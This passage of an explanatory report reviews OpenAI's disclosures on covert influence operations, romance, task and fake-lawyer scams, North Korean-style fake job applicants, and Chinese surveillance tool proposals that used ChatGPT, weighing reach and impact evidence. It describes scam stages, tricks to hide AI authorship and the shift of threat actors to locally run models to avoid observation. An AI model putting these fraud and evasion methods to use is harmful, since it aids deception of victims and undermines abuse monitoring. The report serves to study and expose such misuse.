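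Someone might pay for comments that nobody reads because a client who sees thousands of them may be satisfied whether or not they persuaded any voters. In another case from the same report, OpenAI connected High Five, an operation that praised Philippine President Ferdinand Marcos, to a marketing company in the Philippines. The operation generated several hundred comments for one news report on Facebook, which attracted about 23,000 comments in all. The company also used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign.

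OpenAI's ratings depend on evidence that can turn out to be wrong. It had put Stop News in Category 3 partly because of the operation's supposed partnerships with a Yorkshire church and a Welsh school. By the time OpenAI lowered the rating to Category 2, the operation had moved into short videos, some with an AI-generated newsreader praising Russia. The most popular one on TikTok had 63,300 views and the least popular had 87. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had shared the videos more widely or that news outlets had cited them.

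### Where the larger audiences came from

The Fish Food operation comes closest to testing whether a post's reach depends more on its text or on the account that posts it. Its operators were linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. In one case they generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One tweet had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another had 57 views on an account with 827. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but the writing can't easily explain such a large gap. OpenAI rated the operation at the top of Category 3.

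Other operations reached people through news outlets. In Sponsored Discontent, which OpenAI reported in February 2025, operators who were probably Chinese used ChatGPT to translate and expand Chinese articles about American problems such as homelessness, drug use and political violence. News sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published the Spanish versions, often on the same day. The operators also generated comments on X attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident, but those got little response.

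OpenAI gave Sponsored Discontent a Category 4 rating because the news sites that published its articles had many readers, but OpenAI did not know how many people had read the articles. The operators may have paid for publication, since at least one article carried a "sponsored" label and they had asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a news organization.

In February 2026, OpenAI put two more operations at the low end of Category 4. Trolling Stone defended an alleged Russian cult leader who had been arrested in Argentina, and regional news outlets there appear to have published some of its articles. No Bell, probably from Russia, placed articles on African news sites under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. OpenAI could find no credible evidence that Godsin existed, and his photograph matched that of a law student in St. Petersburg. Both operations had little impact on Facebook.

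These articles are the best evidence that AI can help an operation reach more people. Trolling Stone's Russian-speaking operators could produce articles in Argentine Spanish, and No Bell's operator asked ChatGPT to imitate a human journalist and avoid the long dashes that many readers associate with AI. Editors are probably more likely to accept fluent prose. But someone still had to submit the articles, and OpenAI did not know how Trolling Stone got its work published.

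More recent operations have had mixed results. In June 2026 OpenAI placed Tech and Tariffs, a Chinese campaign against American technology policy, in Category 1. The Russian-run think tank described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reached the low end of Category 3, helped by Telegram channels that generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT wrote posts promoting the think tank, but not the articles on its website. OpenAI checked 36 of those articles and found that 34 were copied from other people's work.

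The highest rating so far, Category 5, went to Dark Clark in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, it was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that reached that category. Its operators ran a fake research center that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that local employees did genuine research for the center, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians. Much of the center's published material seemed to be the employees' work rather than AI's, though the operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. The Iranian operation in the same report, Bogus Bylines, placed almost 100 articles under invented names.

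### Does low engagement mean low effect?

SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence should mean a change in behavior from what would probably have happened without the operation. OpenAI's reports contain no such comparison. Views and shares are at best a step toward measuring influence, because people can see a post without believing it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the narrower criticism that the Breakout Scale suits operations that need to go viral but has limits for those that do not.

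*Generative propaganda* (Wack et al., 2025) studied a Russian-linked website that had begun using AI to produce its articles. After the change, the site published more and covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, its AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the earlier ones. These results agree with OpenAI's finding about output and suggest that operators can publish more without making each article less persuasive.

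Conversations with AI may persuade people more than articles do. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. These conversations changed opinions more than written messages did, and the techniques that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Most of the operations OpenAI found posted short comments and articles. A2Z's fake accounts had a few brief exchanges with real people, but these were very different from the discussions in the experiment.

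The participants in both studies had agreed to read or talk, whereas an influence operation has to find people who will. The experiments show how AI-written propaganda could affect an audience, but OpenAI's reports show that most operations lacked one, so it is unlikely that A2Z or Corrupt Comment changed public opinion much. The effect on readers of the planted news articles is unknown because nobody has surveyed them.

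Some operations don't need a large audience. In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wrote about "cyber special operations", a program to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party and attack foreign politicians. In October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister, but it refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's reports also mentioned experiments with open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5.

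The Takaichi campaign seems to have failed to sway the public. OpenAI found one of the campaign's hashtags on several platforms, but the posts it identified had little or no engagement, and no video on one YouTube channel had more than four views. In the user's own figures for a wider set of activity, fewer than 150 of more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms had received over 300 shares or comments.

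The program's harassment of dissidents is harder to dismiss. The user described spreading a fake obituary of one activist, Jie Lijian, and posing as US immigration officials to warn another dissident about public statements. The user also claimed that operators provoked a critic named Hui Bo into arguments on X, then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that accounts impersonating him filled the search results for his name. If, as the user said, some dissidents posted less or gave up entirely, the operators achieved their aim by reaching a handful of people.

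## How did scammers and people linked to state surveillance use ChatGPT?

Scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate and write messages to their targets. Users who appeared to be linked to the Chinese authorities asked it for proposals, sales pitches and code for monitoring tools, but OpenAI did not see them run such a tool on its models. Both groups' prompts are good evidence of what they wanted, but much weaker evidence of how much money the scammers took or whether anyone used the tools.

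### A romance in translation

A scammer can make money from one person, without the audience an influence operation usually needs. That can take a long conversation, often in a language the scammer doesn't speak, and language models are good at this kind of routine writing. In Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data*, OpenAI investigator Jack Stubbs said scammers usually translate a victim's message, then ask the AI to help with the reply. Most of these requests fall in a grey zone, since someone with a partner abroad might ask for the same translation.

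In the first romance scam that OpenAI described, in February 2025, the scammers used ChatGPT to write replies to men's social media posts. They apparently worked in Cambodia and mainly spoke Chinese. Their accounts had pictures of young women, at least some of them copied from real models or influencers. The scammers typically looked for men over 40, often in medical professions. The posts they replied to were frequently about golf and sometimes years old, and many of the replies ended with a question to encourage an answer.

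If the man answered, the conversation apparently moved to direct messages. Within days the scammer would suggest a more secure app, perhaps claiming not to trust social media. From then on the scammers used ChatGPT mainly to translate their messages from Chinese into Japanese or English and the man's answers back into Chinese. Sometimes they asked it to write a reply as a flirty young woman and supplied her name, job, education and hobbies. Her biography usually included some online investing.

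As the messages became more affectionate, the "woman" would boast of a large profit from cryptocurrency, foreign exchange or gold, often crediting the advice of a relative in finance. She offered to guide the man through the same investment and urged him to transfer money into a trading app. When he tried to withdraw his profits, she told him he first had to pay a fee. The scammers used ChatGPT to write or translate messages at every stage.

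Many attempts failed. Some men recognized the scam, and some of the public comments got no response. Other conversations included references to payments of thousands of dollars, which suggested to OpenAI that the scammers had succeeded at least occasionally, though it could not see the payments. OpenAI shared its findings with Meta, which traced the activity to what seemed to be a new scam compound in Cambodia.

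### Ping, zing and sting

In June 2025 OpenAI named three stages it had seen in this and other scams. The "ping" is the first contact, the "zing" is the attempt to make the target enthusiastic, and the "sting" is the demand for money. OpenAI later widened its definition of the zing to include fear and panic. The pattern is much older than AI, but it is useful for comparing scams that otherwise look different.

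OpenAI's example was Wrong Number, a task scam that probably operated from Cambodia. Task scams offer pay for trivial online work, then demand money before the victim can withdraw the supposed earnings. Wrong Number got its name from a text message, written with ChatGPT, that the scammers sent to seemingly random British phone numbers, including one that belonged to an OpenAI investigator. The operation offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, though some online sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand.

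People who replied went first to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. The early messages on Telegram didn't seem to come from ChatGPT, and they were routine enough to send to everyone. Once people wrote back, the scammers needed ChatGPT to translate between Chinese and languages including English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. They promoted bonuses and sometimes paid a small amount to build trust. At least once, they had ChatGPT write an entire conversation between imaginary workers about their earnings.

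For the sting, scammers asked victims for a deposit of several hundred dollars, a "handling fee", or cryptocurrency that the victims had to buy and send to an unnamed merchant. Some victims demanded refunds, so OpenAI concluded that at least a few had paid. Others defended the supposed employers on social media. Outside reports suggested that some of these companies used new recruits' fees to pay earlier recruits, which might explain why some victims defended them.

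By October 2025, in the second report that lists Flossman as an author, OpenAI had disrupted more networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Most of their requests were still for simple tasks such as translation, but some groups did more:

- A Cambodian group invited Americans to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen "investors" seemed to be discussing their trades. The scammers had written every part and translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block.
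- A center in Myanmar used ChatGPT for office work, including schedules, accounts, and the allocation of desks and dormitories. Some of its workers asked about the criminal penalties for online scams.
- A Nigerian operation asked how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with social media ads and how to hide its location. It also had the model check its ads against a platform's terms of service.

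Scammers in Cambodia also tried to hide their use of AI by telling ChatGPT to remove em dashes, so a message without them could still have come from a model. Stubbs's advice to Fox News was more useful. AI can correct the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give them away, but scammers still follow the same three stages.

### Adding a chatbot

Date Bait, a Cambodian operation that OpenAI described in February 2026, automated part of its conversation with targets. It advertised a dating and escort service called Klub Romantis to Indonesian men, with ad keywords such as "yachts" and "fine dining". The ads led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked what sort of woman and relationship the man wanted, and sent him to Telegram with a promo code. The scammers ran their automation through OpenAI's API, which lets software send requests to a model without anyone typing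 them into ChatGPT.

On Telegram, people using ChatGPT worked alongside the automated system. They directed the men to fake dating platforms, where an AI-generated feed congratulated imaginary clients on completing "missions". A human "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages pressing each man to complete missions of his own, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. Each mission cost more than the last. The scammers called the final and largest payment the "kill". They used ChatGPT to produce daily reports listing the amount they hoped to get from each victim. Once a man had paid as much as he could, the scammers blocked him.

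A person still handled the most lucrative part of the scam. The chatbot probably helped most by greeting everyone who clicked on an ad, so staff could concentrate on men who had already shown interest. OpenAI thought the targeted ads were a key reason people engaged at all. This resembles its finding that propaganda spread further when it came from popular accounts.

OpenAI wrote that Date Bait was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", and Sophia (2026) repeated the figure for Reuters in *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers*. But OpenAI based its assessment of the impact mainly on what the scammers typed, which suggested hundreds of *targets* at a time. OpenAI could not verify that number or the scammers' daily income. It also made a conversion error when it reported that a letter demanded $12,000 to fix an invented data error. The letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, which was worth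 about $1,200.

The same report described False Witness, a scam aimed at people who had already lost money to scammers. Its operators invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the losses, then charged fees in advance. They mostly used ChatGPT for translation, but also for fake bar association cards and for confidentiality agreements meant to stop victims from seeking help elsewhere. The FBI and at least one impersonated law firm had issued warnings about the scam, so in this case the evidence did not come only from OpenAI.

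OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described a network, probably in or near the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran romance, investment and gambling scams and impersonated police. Some of the scammers may have been victims themselves. Users kept records of workers' debts and fines, wrote job ads promising flights and visas, and discussed apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances, but the conversations matched public reports of gangs that trap workers in scam compounds. Banning an account cuts off the gang's access to ChatGPT but does not free a worker who was forced to use it.

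### Fake job applicants

Other scammers targeted employers. In February 2025, OpenAI banned dozens of accounts whose users were inventing applicants for remote jobs. OpenAI could not determine the users' nationality or location, but they behaved like the North Korean workers who, according to Microsoft, Google and others, use false identities to get jobs at Western companies and earn money for their government.

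The users had ChatGPT write résumés and cover letters for each vacancy and create other fake people to provide references. They used it to answer technical questions during interviews. They also had it write posts to recruit real people who would lend their identities or keep a company laptop at home, so that the employee would seem to be in the right country. After apparently getting a job, they used ChatGPT to write code, message coworkers and invent reasons for avoiding video calls.

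In the February cases, users typed the prompts for their AI-generated personas by hand. By June, OpenAI had found users trying to automate the work with scripts that combined a job description, a list of skills and an invented person into a résumé with a consistent work history. The users also seemed to be split between a core group, which built this system and researched ways to control laptops remotely, and contractors, who filled in applications and asked when they would be paid. Some of the applicants may have been in Africa.

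Automation would let the group apply for more jobs, but OpenAI did not know how many the group had got. OpenAI pointed out that using AI at every stage had exposed the whole process to investigators. An employer might see only a good résumé and an employee who never turned on the camera.

### How much fraud involves AI?

When OpenAI describes scam cases, it often includes its estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. It has not published how it made this estimate, and its descriptions of what it counted don't match each other.

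OpenAI's publications differ on what the estimate compares. In late September 2025, *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* attributed the estimate to Stubbs and compared people protecting themselves with attempts by scammers. It also put "scam checks" at around 15 million messages a month. The October report compared how often people used ChatGPT for each purpose, and added "up to". OpenAI's recap of an event where Stubbs spoke compared scam-detection interactions with scammers' attempts, while another OpenAI summary compared interactions on both sides.

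The ratio of protective use to scam use depends on whether it counts people or messages. Suppose a scammer makes 300 translation requests while cheating one person, and three other people each send one message asking about a suspicious text. The people protecting themselves outnumber the scammer three to one, but the scammer's messages outnumber theirs a hundred to one. OpenAI also can't count the scammers it fails to recognize, and many of their prompts look ordinary, so the true ratio could be lower.

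The 15 million messages suggest that many people find ChatGPT useful for checking scams, and OpenAI saw it correctly identify every scam operation in the October report. The estimate doesn't measure how much money those checks saved. In a survey that OpenAI cited, 16 percent of older Americans had used AI to help spot a scam, compared with 36 percent of all adults, although the older group was more worried about scams.

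The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) offers a measure that doesn't depend on OpenAI. Its report on 2025 counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. According to PPC Land, 22,364 complaints referred to AI, with losses of more than $893 million. That was about 2 percent of all complaints and 4 percent of the $20.877 billion in total losses. Investment scams accounted for much of the AI-related losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* put confirmed AI-assisted losses at $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud. For comparison, IC3 recorded $929 million in losses from romance and similar confidence scams, with or without AI.

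These figures probably miss most of the uses OpenAI described. A victim may notice a fake video of a celebrity, but is unlikely to know that a scammer used ChatGPT to translate an affectionate message. The FBI said the count could be too low. Some complaints may mention AI for another reason, such as a scammer's promise of an AI trading program. The figures cover every company's AI tools, so they can't show how much of the fraud involved ChatGPT.

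### Surveillance tools that ran elsewhere

The surveillance cases involved far fewer users, who mostly used ChatGPT for help with documents and code. In February 2025 OpenAI described Peer Review, a group of accounts that probably originated in China. The users wrote what looked like sales pitches for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", a tool that supposedly collected posts from X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. It was meant to find discussions of Chinese politics, especially calls to join human rights protests, and report them to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that their findings had been sent to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain.

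One account used ChatGPT to debug code for the tool. The code most often specified a small version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, to analyze the posts. The code is better evidence of an attempt to build the tool than the sales pitches are, but OpenAI could not see whether or where anyone had used it. OpenAI also could not verify the claims about embassies and agents, which a seller would have had reason to exaggerate.

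The users may also have done a little of the monitoring with ChatGPT. They asked it to translate and analyze screenshots of English-language documents, some of which were announcements of protests in Western cities for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China. OpenAI did not know how the users had obtained the documents.

In October 2025 OpenAI reported banning several more users who seemed to have links to Chinese government entities. One wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would search for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. Another asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The proposal, which did not define "high-risk", described a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people it classed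 as Uyghur-related and high-risk were traveling.

The user asked for a proposal, not for help building the system. OpenAI could not confirm what technology the user had in mind or whether any Chinese government entity had used such a system. It also believed that these users were individuals acting on their own rather than institutions adopting ChatGPT. Other users tried to investigate particular critics. One asked who funded an X account that criticized the Chinese government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question.

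A ban can stop users like these from editing, translating and programming with ChatGPT, but it can't shut down a tool that runs on a downloaded copy of Llama. The users could also take their documents and code to another model, much as A2Z's operators seem to have done with their propaganda. The main benefit may be the information OpenAI gets before it closes the accounts. Without that information, outsiders might not have learned that anyone had proposed the Uyghur warning system.

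That source of information may not last. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that within a year threat actors would run models on their own computers, where AI companies could not observe them. The prediction was at least partly right. The user who reported on China's "cyber special operations" described using locally run models, but still brought the status reports to ChatGPT for editing. In June 2026 OpenAI could not tell why the people behind two Chinese influence operations had chosen American models over Chinese ones. One of these people had asked for a system to monitor "key persons" online. Anyone who had switched completely to a private model would not appear in OpenAI's records.
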